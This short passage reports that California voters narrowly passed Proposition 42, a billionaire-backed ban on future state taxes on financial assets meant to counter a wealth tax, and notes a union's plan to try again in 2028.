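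California's voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Billionaires had put it on the ballot to counter the wealth tax, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). State lawmakers can't overturn the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would also have to persuade voters to undo the ban.
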